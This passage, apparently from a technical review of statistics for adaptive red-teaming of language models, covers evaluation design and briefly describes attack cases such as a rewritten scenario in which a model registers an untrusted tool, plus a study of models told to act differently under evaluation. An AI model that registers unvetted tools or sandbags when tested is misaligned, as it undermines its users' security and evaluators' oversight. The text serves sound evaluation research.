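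Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the person-fit check to detect models that behave differently under evaluation. In one experiment, they instructed models to be as cautious as possible, but only in their weakest category of harm. This moved the estimated abilities by only about 0.2 to 0.4 logits, but the check flagged 90% of the runs, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It might also flag Model B, whose weakness is also confined to a few cells. A flag would mean that B's single score is misleading, but the evaluator would still have to find the cells responsible.

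### Several scales instead of one

The evaluator can estimate several abilities for a model if one can't describe it. Across eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, so averaging the two scores would hide a trade-off.

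The reference models used by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern. Of the nine, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest ability at refusing harmful requests and the lowest ability in the over-refusal category. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation gives each category its own scale, so this reversal doesn't distort the results, but a model's weakness in one context within a category still would.

A single category can also mix prompts that measure different things. Ai2, a research institute, found that results on the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark were more closely related to safety, while results on the harmless ones were more closely related to general reasoning.

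The number of scales is limited because calibrating each one takes enough models. When Wang and colleagues tried two and three abilities per category, the fit to the data improved but predictions of unseen results got much worse, because nine models were too few. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that some common estimation methods can give unreliable rankings and item estimates if the set of models is small or their abilities aren't normally distributed. Even with plenty of models, a scale calibrated on earlier ones has no dimension for a weakness that first appears in B.

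### What new items cost

Calibrating even one scale takes many runs. With nine reference models, 500 items and 40 attempts, Wang and colleagues needed up to 180,000 runs per category, although stopping early on uninformative items saved about 15% on average. Calibrating each of 60 cells separately would take up to 10.8 million runs, whereas B itself answers 1,000 items in the test.

Placing new items on an existing scale takes fewer runs than building one, but every model that needs new items requires more runs. Fifty new items take 18,000 runs on the reference models. If a generator wrote 400 follow-up items for B, calibrating them the same way would take 144,000 runs. One attempt per reference model would reduce this to 3,600, but nine passes or failures give little information about an item's difficulty.

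Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that calibration is worthwhile when evaluators reuse a benchmark for many models, but may not be for a single evaluation. They also warn that the estimated difficulties depend on the set of models used to estimate them, so an evaluator may have to recalibrate the bank as models change.

An evaluator with a calibrated item bank could use it only to compare A and B, and leave B's follow-up items off the scale. If ten adaptive items per category were enough, the comparison would take 100 tests per model instead of 600. But 100 tests is fewer than two per cell, so the evaluator would still need a broader baseline to decide where to follow up.

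## Are the weakest cells really the weakest?

If a model fails three of ten tests in one cell, the cell may be weak, or the evaluator may have had bad luck. In a grid of 60 cells, some will look weak by chance, and follow-up tests aimed at those cells are wasted.

Model A fails 10% of the time everywhere, so it has no weak cells. Any one of its cells has a 7% chance of showing at least three failures in the baseline. The chance that at least one of the 60 does so is

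1 − (1 − 0.070)^60 ≈ 99%,

and on average about four of them will. The worst cell shows at least four failures 54% of the time. An evaluator who asks for A's worst cells will therefore almost always get a plausible list, and the list means nothing.

The baseline does much better on Model B. A cell that fails 40% of the time has at least two failures in 95% of baselines, so listing every cell with two or more failures finds about 3.8 of the four weak cells on average. Each of the other 56 cells has a 1.6% chance of reaching two failures, which adds about 0.9 sound cells to the list. Most of the uncertainty is about cells with exactly two failures, where sound cells outnumber weak ones by nearly two to one.

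The same threshold would flag about 16 cells in A. Before following up, the evaluator can check whether the failure counts vary more than they would by chance. If A's cells all had the same failure rate, the variance of their counts should be about 0.9, and it is. The same assumption for B gives a variance of about 0.43, but the actual variance is about 1.24, nearly three times as much. That is strong evidence that B has weak cells, though it doesn't show which they are.

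### Regression to the mean

A cell's failure count depends on its true failure rate and on luck. Choosing the cells with the highest counts favors those with bad luck, which doesn't carry over to new tests. On average, A's four worst cells have about 12 failures in their 40 baseline tests, or 30%. On fresh items they fail 10% of the time, like all the others. A developer who changed the model between the two runs could easily mistake this drop, which is regression to the mean, for a successful repair.

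The effect is largest in cells with low true failure rates. B's weak cells that reach the threshold of two failures have an average observed failure rate of 42%, close to their true rate of 40%. The sound cells that reach it average 21%, ten times their true rate.

For this reason, the baseline items used to select a cell shouldn't be included in the estimate of its failure rate without an adjustment. If the evaluator ran ten more items in each of A's worst four cells and pooled them with the baseline, the estimate would be 20%, twice the true rate. With 100 more items per cell, it would be 12%, because a larger follow-up reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

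### Confirming with fresh items

The simplest remedy is a confirmation set, because then only fresh items count towards a selected cell's failure rate.

Suppose the evaluator flags every cell with at least two baseline failures, runs 25 fresh items in each, and calls a cell weak if at least seven fail. A cell that fails 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance of reaching seven, while a cell that fails 40% of the time has a 93% chance. For B, this takes about 118 extra tests and confirms 3.5 of the four weak cells on average. For A, it takes about 396 because so many cells are flagged, and the chance of wrongly confirming a cell is about one in seven. Both totals fit the budget of 400.

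The drawback is that each flagged cell's ten baseline results no longer help to measure it. The confirmation items also have to be new, because repeating the same items, as Kim and colleagues did with maths problems, can't correct for an unlucky choice of items. If three of the ten baseline items in a cell happened to be unusually hard, they will still be hard the second time.

### Allowing for sixty comparisons

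Another remedy is to require stronger evidence from the baseline itself. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes how false alarms accumulate when software searches a dataset for groups on which a model does badly. If each test for a weak group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and 60 have a 95% chance.

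The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually less strict, because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cells that are false alarms. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each cell, which here is the chance of seeing at least that many failures if the cell's true rate were 10%. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is at most its rank times 10%/60. They flag that cell and every cell before it in the ranking.

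With ten items per cell, a cell needs five failures to qualify, or four if at least eight cells have that many. This threshold nearly eliminates false alarms in A but also misses most of B's weak cells.

| Rule | Total tests | B's weak cells found (of 4) | A's cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 failures in 10 | 600 | 3.8 | 15.8 |
| At least 3 failures in 10 | 600 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
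| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, 10 items per cell | 600 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, 30 items per cell | 1,800 | 3.6 | under 0.1 |
| At least 2 in 10, then at least 7 in 25 fresh items | about 720 for B, 1,000 for A | 3.5 | 0.15 |

Tripling the baseline also solves the problem, but most of the extra tests go to cells that never looked weak. The confirmation set works almost as well with far fewer tests.

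Benjamini–Hochberg also requires the evaluator to know in advance how many comparisons there will be. The evaluator can easily count them in a fixed grid, but not when a language model keeps proposing new contexts. Chung and colleagues use alpha-investing for such open-ended searches. It starts with a permitted amount of error, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery. In their experiment on census data, it was slightly more accurate than the two other corrections.

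### Borrowing evidence from other cells

The evaluator can also adjust the baseline rates instead of replacing them. A hierarchical model estimates all the cells together and pulls each one towards what its category and context would predict. A simple version is

adjusted rate = (f + k × m) / (n + k),

where f is the number of failures in n tests, m is the predicted rate, and k is the number of imaginary tests that the prediction is worth. The data determine k. If the cells differ no more than chance would make them differ, k is very large and every cell gets roughly the average rate. The more they really differ, the smaller k becomes.

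For A, a cell with three failures in ten would have an adjusted rate close to 10%, or perhaps 14% if the counts varied more than usual. For B, k is about 3.8. If m is B's average of 4.5%, a cell with four failures has an adjusted rate of 30%, and a cell with two has a rate of 16%.

The prediction matters more when categories differ. With the same k, an observed three failures in ten is adjusted to 22% if the cell's category and context predict 2%, and to 29% if they predict 25%. This helps when weaknesses run through a whole category or context, but hurts when the model has one bad cell in an otherwise sound category, which is the kind of weakness a grid of cells is meant to find. B's weak cells actually fail 40% of the time, so even the mildly adjusted estimate of 30% is too low.

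Hierarchical estimates can also look more certain than they are. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a hierarchical model in simulations for the UK AI Security Institute. Intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

### How a search biases its own records

So far, every cell has had the same number of baseline tests. An adaptive rule such as Thompson sampling introduces a subtler error in the opposite direction. Statisticians study such rules as solutions to the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. Each cell is a slot machine, or "arm", and a failure is the reward.

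Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under common rules of this kind, every arm's recorded mean is too low on average. This happens because an arm that does well by luck gets more tests, which bring its mean back towards the truth, while one that does badly by luck gets fewer, so its low mean stays uncorrected.

In one of their examples, two cells both fail 40% of the time. The evaluator tests each once, then gives a third test to the cell with more failures, or to cell 1 if they are tied. In 24% of cases, cell 1 passes and cell 2 fails, so cell 1 gets no second test and its recorded failure rate stays at 0%. In all other cases, cell 1 gets a second test. Its recorded failure rate averages 35.2% across all outcomes. Cell 2 doesn't get the third test when the cells are tied, so its average is even lower, at 32.8%.

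In red-teaming, this bias makes cells look safer than they are. In simulations with one well-known bandit rule, Nie and colleagues found that the bias soon disappeared for the best arm but could persist for the others. Low failure rates are therefore least trustworthy in the cells that were tested least.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

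bias = −Cov(recorded rate, number of tests) / expected number of tests.

If a cell tends to get more tests when its recorded rate is high, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. But this applies to a cell the evaluator picked in advance. Shin and colleagues show that choosing the arm with the highest average biases that average upward, for the same reason as in A's baseline. Stopping on a high result also biases it upward. Suppose a cell fails 10% of the time, and an evaluator tests it until the first failure, then reports one failure in that many tests. The reported rate will average 26%.

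A red-team search may do all of this at once. Shin and colleagues proved that, for one bandit rule, the upward error outweighs the downward one, so the chosen arm's average is always too high. They left open whether other rules for finding the best arm have the same effect, so we can't assume that the two errors cancel out. Testing the chosen cells on fresh items avoids both errors. To correct the estimates for cells that the search dropped, the evaluator has to retest some of those too.

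### When the judge creates the weak cell

None of these remedies helps if the judge is wrong. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in a medical cell. The judge catches 90% of those failures but also flags 30% of the acceptable answers, because frank medical advice looks dangerous. The cell then appears to fail 31% of the time. A selection rule will send more tests there, and a confirmation set marked by the same judge will seem to confirm the weakness, because the judge will make the same mistakes on the new items.

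*EvalTree* reports a case of this with human judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of requests described as being about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The stronger models' apparent weakness was therefore partly due to the voters' preferences.

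People can expose such a cell by checking a small sample of its flagged answers. In the medical example, only about 6% of the flagged answers are real failures, so someone who read 20 of them would expect to find about one. If a cell really failed 40% of the time and the judge wrongly flagged only 5% of acceptable answers, more than 90% of the flagged answers would be real failures. People have to sample each suspicious cell separately, because a judge that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate in the few cells where the search concentrates.

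### Do weak groups hold up on new data?

The best empirical evidence comes from slice discovery, in which an algorithm searches a model's results for groups, or slices, with high error rates. The slices have no names, so a person has to look at each slice's examples and guess what they have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often these guesses were right. The researchers used a model that detected objects in photographs and asked 15 computer-science students to describe 12 slices each. A student might write that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of that type of object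 in general.

They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct.

| Source of the examples | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino, a slice-discovery algorithm | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice-discovery algorithm | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was clearly better than showing people random errors. Descriptions that fit their slices well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in an algorithm's slice matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all the algorithms' slices.

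Johnson and colleagues think this probably happens because the algorithms look for errors, so they may pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. For example, the model could fail on five photographs of broccoli on pizza and succeed on fifty others. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats a discovered slice as a hypothesis to be checked on all the examples that fit the description.

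The results in *EvalTree* are more encouraging. It sorts benchmark questions into a tree of skills and marks the branches where a language model performs significantly below a chosen level. The model generally performed below that level on new questions from those branches too, even when they came from a different benchmark, such as college mathematics instead of competition problems.

The difference may come from how the methods form their groups. The tree groups questions by what they require, without using the model's errors, whereas Domino and PlaneSpot use those errors to form their slices. A grid of cells fixed before testing doesn't depend on the errors either, so its weak cells should hold up better than discovered slices. The tree's branches also had to contain a minimum number of questions. *EvalTree* doesn't correct its significance tests for multiple comparisons, which would matter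 much more with only ten items per cell.

### When to stop testing a cell

An evaluator who checks the results after every test and stops as soon as a cell looks weak will eventually label sound cells as weak. One way to account for this is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes it as a bet against a hypothesis. The bet is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. *CELEUS* (2026) states that, when testing language models, rejecting the hypothesis once the winnings reach 1/α keeps the chance of ever rejecting it falsely at or below α.

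Suppose the hypothesis is that a cell fails at most 10% of the time, and the evaluator bets that it fails 40% of the time. The stake starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 4 (40%/10%), and each pass multiplies it by two-thirds (60%/90%). If the cell fails 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the evaluator can't expect to win. To keep the risk of any false alarm across 60 cells to 5%, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis for a cell only if its stake reaches 60 × 20 = 1,200.

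After the baseline, a cell with four failures in ten stands at about 22. If it truly fails 40% of the time, it needs roughly 13 more tests to reach 1,200. One of A's cells with three failures stands at about 4 and will probably fall. The baseline results can count here because the high threshold already allows for choosing among 60 cells. But the items must still be a random sample from the cell, so a generator that writes harder items after each failure would break the guarantee.

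Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use this kind of bet to test whether a model has any weak group. The auditor can switch between groups at will and carry the winnings from one to the next. In their experiments, the test sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. It doesn't identify the worst group or estimate its failure rate. Passing one auditor's test is also little evidence of a model's safety unless that auditor's strategy would eventually have found a weak group if one existed.

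It takes many more tests to show that a cell is sound than to show that it is weak. About 23 tests are enough to show that a cell that fails 40% of the time has a failure rate above 10%. With a similar bet in the other direction and the same threshold, it takes about 138 tests to show that a cell that fails 2% of the time has a rate below 10%. Showing this for all 56 of B's sound cells would take more than 7,000 tests.

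Pilditch's software, optstop, instead stops testing a group when the interval around its estimated score is narrow enough. In nine trial evaluations with about 2,000 planned tests each, this would have saved 57% to 97% of the tests and changed the scores very little. But if the interval can extend no more than 2.5 points either side of the estimate, a cell that fails 40% of the time needs about 1,800 independent tests, even though it is obviously weak long before then. A fallback rule ends testing earlier if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

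Pilditch argues that Bayesian estimates remain valid under any stopping rule, but warns that choosing items adaptively can undermine the decision to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* is more cautious about a related tool, the Bayes factor, which is unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions.

To decide where to send repairs, an evaluator usually needs to know only which side of a limit each cell is on. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) describes a procedure that reports each arm as soon as it is clearly above a threshold. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) describes one that keeps testing only the arms whose side is still unknown. With a limit of 10%, the evaluator could stop testing B's weak cells early. A's cells are all exactly at the limit, so no number of tests would reliably place them on one side,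 and the evaluator needs to set a maximum number per cell. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, have the same problem when ranking whole models, and report a tie if two models are still too close to separate when the budget runs out. A's evaluator could likewise report 60 cells in no particular order.

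## Does concentrating the tests find more, or does something else?

CART made every model with a baseline fail more often than a fixed set of prompts did. The increase could come from concentrating the tests, but it could also come from the items themselves, because CART writes its own and a better-written item can make a model fail in a cell where it had looked sound. Which of these is responsible matters to anyone deciding whether to give up a common test, because an evaluator can rewrite items without adapting the test to each model and give every model the same rewritten ones.

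### What the CART runs found

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. They started from three families of stored cases.

| Family | Stored cases | Main sources | Adaptive tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 76 | Case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 1,000 |
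| JAH | 760 | JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AgentHarm, three benchmarks of harmful requests and tasks | 1,000 |
| Agentic | 3,254 | Two public benchmarks for models that use tools | 3,200 |

For the static comparison, the researchers sent the stored prompts to each model unchanged. In the adaptive runs, Claude wrote the test items, sometimes starting from a stored case. Gemini judged the answers in both the static and adaptive runs.

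On the Frontier cases, the gap was widest where the stored prompts had found almost nothing. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM were especially sensitive to the adaptive tests, while Claude remained fairly robust. On JAH, the failure rate rose for all seven models, including by 15 percentage points for GLM. Grok's rose only moderately because the stored prompts had already exposed much of its weakness. Claude did well on the stored prompts but much worse on the adaptive ones.

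The contrast was largest in the agentic cases, where the stored prompts found almost no failures and the adaptive runs found many in every model. Malicious tool registration, in which the model accepts a new tool offered by an untrusted source, accounted for the largest share of both the tests and the failures. The overall failure rate for these runs is therefore a poor measure of the other weaknesses, which got far fewer tests.

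Zhang and colleagues caution that these rates do not show "how often failures occur in real deployments". The adaptive runs still found more failures, and that difference needs explaining.

### Where the adaptive run found less

The JAH results also include average risk scores for different abilities. A pass scores 0, and a failure can score up to 5 depending on its severity, likely reach and reproducibility, and on the judge's confidence. The stored prompts covered only three abilities in all seven models. The table gives the adaptive score first, then the static score.

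| Target model | Domain judgement | Instruction following | Keeping tool use within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.07 / 0.53 | 2.85 / 1.41 | 1.19 / 0.31 |
| Gemini | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0 / 0.26 |
| Claude | 0.06 / 0.17 | 1.60 / 0.07 | 0 / 0.04 |
| Grok | 0.99 / 0.35 | 1.22 / 0.39 | 1.15 / 1.08 |
| GLM | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 0.11 |
| Kimi | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0 / 0.12 |
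| GPT | 1.01 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0 | 0 / 0.08 |

The adaptive run found less risk than the stored prompts did in eight of the 21 comparisons. In four of the eight, it found no tool-use failures in models where the stored prompts had found some. An evaluator who ran only the adaptive test would have missed those failures. CART chooses among risk categories, not abilities, so nothing makes it return to an ability where a model is known to fail. Some of the differences may also be noise, but readers can't check this because the researchers don't give the number of tests behind each score.

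### Four differences between the two arms

The adaptive and static runs differ in at least four ways. CART chooses where to put the tests, and it rewrites the stored cases or invents new ones. It also tests for kinds of failure that the stored prompts hardly cover. On the Frontier family, it runs about 13 times as many tests as there are stored cases.

The change in coverage could matter a lot on JAH. Its stored prompts are mostly harmful requests, which a model passes by refusing. The adaptive runs had high failure rates for over-refusal, hallucination, poorly expressed uncertainty and false or improper claims about the model's own origins. Jailbreak susceptibility, which is closest to what the stored prompts test, had one of the lowest failure rates. Part of the gain may come from testing things the models do badly, which a fixed test could also cover.

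Moving tests between cells can't raise the overall failure rate above the rate in the worst cell. In the agentic family, the models almost never failed on the stored prompts, so even the best allocation of those prompts would have produced few failures. New wording or new scenarios must have contributed to the gain there.

One of the published agentic examples shows how large the change can be. The stored prompt warned that the new tool came from an unverified source and told the model not to act on unvetted tools, and the model refused. In the rewritten scenario, the model came across the tool during an ordinary task, without that warning, and registered it. Both items test the same weakness, so placement can't explain the different results. The model never used the tool, and a content filter blocked its final answer, but the judge still counted the registration as a serious failure.

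Concentrating the tests may well have added to the gain once rewriting had exposed the weakness. The Frontier results are less clear on this. Across the seven models, CART put most of its tests into two categories, uncertainty calibration and cascading hallucination (an early falsehood that the model carries through later steps). It put fewer into exposure of the model's identity, the category with the highest failure rate. Pooling seven models could produce this pattern even if the rule worked well in each run, but the pattern would be unexpected if the gain came mainly from testing more where models fail most.

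Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate what each component contributes. The paper has no run that keeps CART's generator but spreads the tests evenly across categories.

### Changing who writes the items

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment with Kimi as the only target model. It paired each of the seven models as generator with each of the seven as judge, for a total of 49 adaptive runs on the Frontier cases, all using the same selection rule. The table shows how the failure rate varied across judges for each generator.

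| Generator | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 57.8% | 27.7% | 77.0% |
| Grok | 25.8% | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek | 23.3% | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Kimi | 21.1% | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Claude | 20.6% | 9.7% | 27.0% |
| GLM | 13.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 12.7% | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| None (stored prompts) | 2.9% | 0% | 5.5% |

The main experiments used Claude as generator and Gemini as judge. On Kimi, that pairing gave a failure rate of 9.7%, compared with 4.1% for the static test's stored prompts. With GPT as generator and the same judge, the rate was 77%. Changing the generator therefore raised the failure rate much more than switching from the static test to CART did.

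According to Zhang and colleagues, the choice of generator explains 73.9% of the variation among the 49 runs and the choice of judge explains 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% comes from particular generator-judge pairings and from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pairing. These shares depend heavily on GPT. Without its seven runs as generator, the generator explains about 40% of the variation, the judge about 22% and the remainder about 38%. GPT was an exceptionally good generator for this target, but the results from the other six generators don't show that the judge hardly matters.

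A good generator also affects placement, because the failures it produces guide where the next tests go. If this kept improving placement, the model should fail later tests more often than earlier ones. In the seven runs with GPT as generator, the failure rate averaged 57.7% over the first 225 tests, and the published averages imply about 58% over the next 60. The rate may have stayed flat because CART found the weak categories early. It also had limited room to rise, since even perfect placement can't raise a rate of 58% by more than a factor of 1.7.

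### How far the judges agree

A lenient or erratic judge could also produce a high failure rate. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was generator, target and judge, and had the other six models review every verdict.

| Category | Cases | Reviews that agreed with the verdict | Reviews that accepted the full judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 75 | 97.1% | 95.3% |
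| Cascading hallucination | 38 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Prompt injection | 27 | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Use of specialist knowledge for harm | 20 | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Goal drift | 14 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Uncertainty calibration | 13 | 98.7% | 89.7% |
| Jailbreak susceptibility | 10 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Over-refusal | 10 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Nine others, mostly about tools and agents | 75 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 282 | 98.9% | 97.5% |

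Reviewers accepted the full judgement only if they approved of its reasoning, evidence and scores as well as its verdict. They did so least often for uncertainty calibration, one of the two categories that received most of the tests in the Frontier runs. But they almost always agreed on whether the model had failed, which is the only part of the judgement that CART's selection rule uses.

The high agreement is partly due to the design. The reviewers were all AI models, and they could see the original verdict while forming their own. Kimi failed 17.5% of the time in that pairing, so most of the cases were probably passes, and clear passes are easy to agree on.

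The audit also doesn't explain the largest differences between judges. With GPT as generator, the failure rate was 28% when Claude judged and 77% when Gemini did. The audit covered Kimi's items rather than GPT's, and GPT's may have produced more borderline answers. The judges' verdicts may also have steered the runs towards different tests. Having all seven judges mark the same set of answers to GPT's items would show how much of the gap comes from differences in strictness.

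### Ablations of another search

Wei and colleagues searched for failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran several ablations, in which they removed one part of the search and measured what was lost. The complete search found 47 confirmed failures. With the same number of queries, an automated attack generator called AdvPrompter found 23, prompts built from templates found 18, three human experts found 12 and random prompts found 5.

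| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories covered, of six |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47 | 6 |
| No limit on the number of prompts | 52 | 6 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 |
| No repeated alteration of prompts | 35 | 5 |
| No model-written prompts | 31 | 6 |
| No collected starting cases | 28 | 4 |

Without the coverage requirement, the search could concentrate its tests, but it found slightly fewer failures. Removing the parts that supply or rewrite prompts reduced the number of failures found by 12 to 19. In every category, the complete search found between 1.75 and 2.7 times as many failures as AdvPrompter. If this advantage came from putting tests in the weakest categories, it should be larger in some categories and small or absent in others.

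These counts come from one target model, and differences of a few failures may not mean much. Two of the paper's tables also give different counts, 35 and 42 failures, for what seems to be the same version of the search, the one without repeated alteration. The larger losses still suggest that the source and wording of the prompts mattered more here than concentration.

### Random and learned selection from one pool

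Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for adaptive selection in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They kept the generator and judge the same and changed only how they chose the generator's inputs, which were always a harmful request and a tactic from one large pool. In one arm, they drew the combination at random. In the other two, a learned rule chose it. The cautious version of the rule explored more, while the aggressive version relied more on what had already worked. Each arm had 10,000 trials per target.

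| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Learned selection found more failures than random selection, up to five times as many, but many of them involved the same requests. Against Llama-3-70B, random selection produced 876 failures from 864 different requests, the aggressive rule 4,500 from 1,052, and the cautious rule 1,552 from 1,321. The aggressive rule therefore found only 22% more failing requests than random selection, while the cautious rule found 53% more. The cautious rule also found more failing requests than the aggressive one on the other two models. A developer who wants to know the range of harmful requests that get through would have learned more from the cautious rule, even though its failure rate was lower.

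Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement. The learned rule chose tactics as well as requests, so some of its gain may come from learning how to rewrite requests. The only judge was an AI model, and the aggressive rule could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*ANGLER* (2026) reports a smaller effect for web agents, which are AI models that operate websites. Every version of its test made 100 attempts on each of nine websites. The full system succeeded in 14.6% of attempts. Without its learned selection rule it succeeded in 10.3%, without feedback from earlier attempts in 11.3%, and without rewriting during the run in 12.0%. Removing the selection rule lowered success the most, but with 900 attempts per version, the gaps between the three reduced versions could easily be due to chance. Because every website got the same number of attempts, the rule also can't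 have gained anything by moving tests from strong sites to weak ones.

*REPRO* (2026) found no significant loss from replacing Thompson sampling with a random choice of strategy. That is weak evidence against adaptive selection, because the test had only 50 cases and a success rate as high as 98%, which left almost no room to detect an improvement.

### Separate tests of placement and wording

In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined where to place tests separately from how to word them, using AI coding assistants. Their grid combined bug types, coding contexts (such as a web server or a command-line program) and other features. When they removed coding contexts from the grid, the share of successful tests on four models fell from 99–100% to 75–91%. When they removed bug types, it fell only to 92–98%. So context was worth including in the grid, at least for these models.

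The test of wording used a different task, security advice. Removing the step that rephrased refused requests lowered the success rate on five systems by 8 to 48 percentage points. Because the tasks differ, the results can't show whether placement or wording mattered more, but both clearly contributed.

In a simulation, Xu and colleagues also compared their selection rule with a standard bandit rule. Their rule found weaknesses faster over the first 100 to 300 conversations, and then the two converged. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury likewise found that the choice of tests matters most when the budget is small.

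The judge is a weak point in the coding results. For assistants trained with one type of defence, only 20% of the answers the judge flagged as vulnerable actually were. An adaptive search that relied on those flags would direct many of its tests at failures that don't exist.

### A sixfold advantage that mostly disappeared

Broken testing tools can also make adaptation look better than it is. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) compared rules for scheduling an automated scanner that looks for security holes in websites. In the first campaign, the adaptive rules collected six times as much evidence as the fixed ones on one target. But some of the scanner's tools were broken, and much of the advantage came from how the rules divided their time around those tools.

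Moutesidis removed two faulty tools and ran the comparison again on five targets. The fixed rules closed much of the gap and tied with the adaptive ones on two targets. The three adaptive rules, including one that didn't learn from rewards, all collected the same amount of evidence. In the three larger campaigns, none of the rules captured a flag, the hidden marker that proves a successful break-in.

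Another problem was that one tool saved an empty web address each time it ran, so the scoring system treated every repetition as new. As a result, two runs that both kept repeating a failing tool scored +44.4 and −8.1. These runs tested websites, not a language model, but a similar logging error could affect red-teaming. If timeouts or unreadable answers are logged as failures, an adaptive rule will send more tests to whichever cell produces them, and if they are logged as passes, it will stop testing a cell that nobody has really tested.

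### An experiment with four arms

An evaluator could separate the effect of placement from that of rewriting by testing both original and rewritten items, each spread evenly in one run and concentrated in the weakest cells in another. The table shows the expected number of failures in 400 follow-up tests of the invented models A and B, assuming that the evaluator knows which cells are weakest. It also assumes that rewriting raises B's failure rate from 40% to 60% in its four weak cells and from 2% to 6% elsewhere, and A's from 10% to 60% everywhere.

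| Arm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original items, spread evenly | 40 | 18 |
| Original items, concentrated | 40 | 160 |
| Rewritten items, spread evenly | 240 | 38 |
| Rewritten items, concentrated | 240 | 240 |

A comparison like CART's has only the top and bottom rows, where adaptive testing seems to help greatly for both models. The middle rows show that A's whole gain comes from rewriting, while concentration matters much more for B. For A, the evaluator could drop adaptation and use the rewritten items as a common test without losing anything.

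*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers parts of this design. One version of its system only selected items from a fixed pool, and another also edited them. Both used past results to predict which items were likely to cause a failure, and both penalized items that resembled ones that had already caused failures. Adding a third version that edits randomly chosen items would show what editing achieves without this selection.

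In the four arms, the generator shouldn't see earlier results, or the rewriting would be adaptive too. CART's generator does see them, so a fifth arm that gives the generator feedback but spreads the tests evenly would measure how much the feedback helps. The original and rewritten items should test the same categories, and the judge shouldn't know which arm an answer comes from. People should check a sample from each arm, in case rewriting makes the judge less accurate. The evaluator should also count distinct failure modes, because a raw count can be very misleading, as with the aggressive rule used by Zymet and colleagues.

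Rewritten items need their own baseline run because they may expose weak cells that the original items miss. With two baselines of 600 tests and four arms of 400, the experiment takes 2,800 tests per model. One early failure can redirect an adaptive run, so each arm needs several repetitions with different random choices. Running the whole experiment five times would take 14,000 tests per model, less than half the 30,000 trials that Zymet and colleagues ran on each model.

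## Do the failures found belong to one model only?

The follow-up run on Model B produces 160 items that B failed, and reusing them risks two kinds of overfitting. An evaluator might give them to Model A instead of writing new ones, but the items may fit B's particular weaknesses and so make B look worse than other models. B's developer will repair B and rerun the items to see whether the repair worked, but the repair may fit the items, so that B's score on them improves while the weakness remains.

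### Giving B's failures to A

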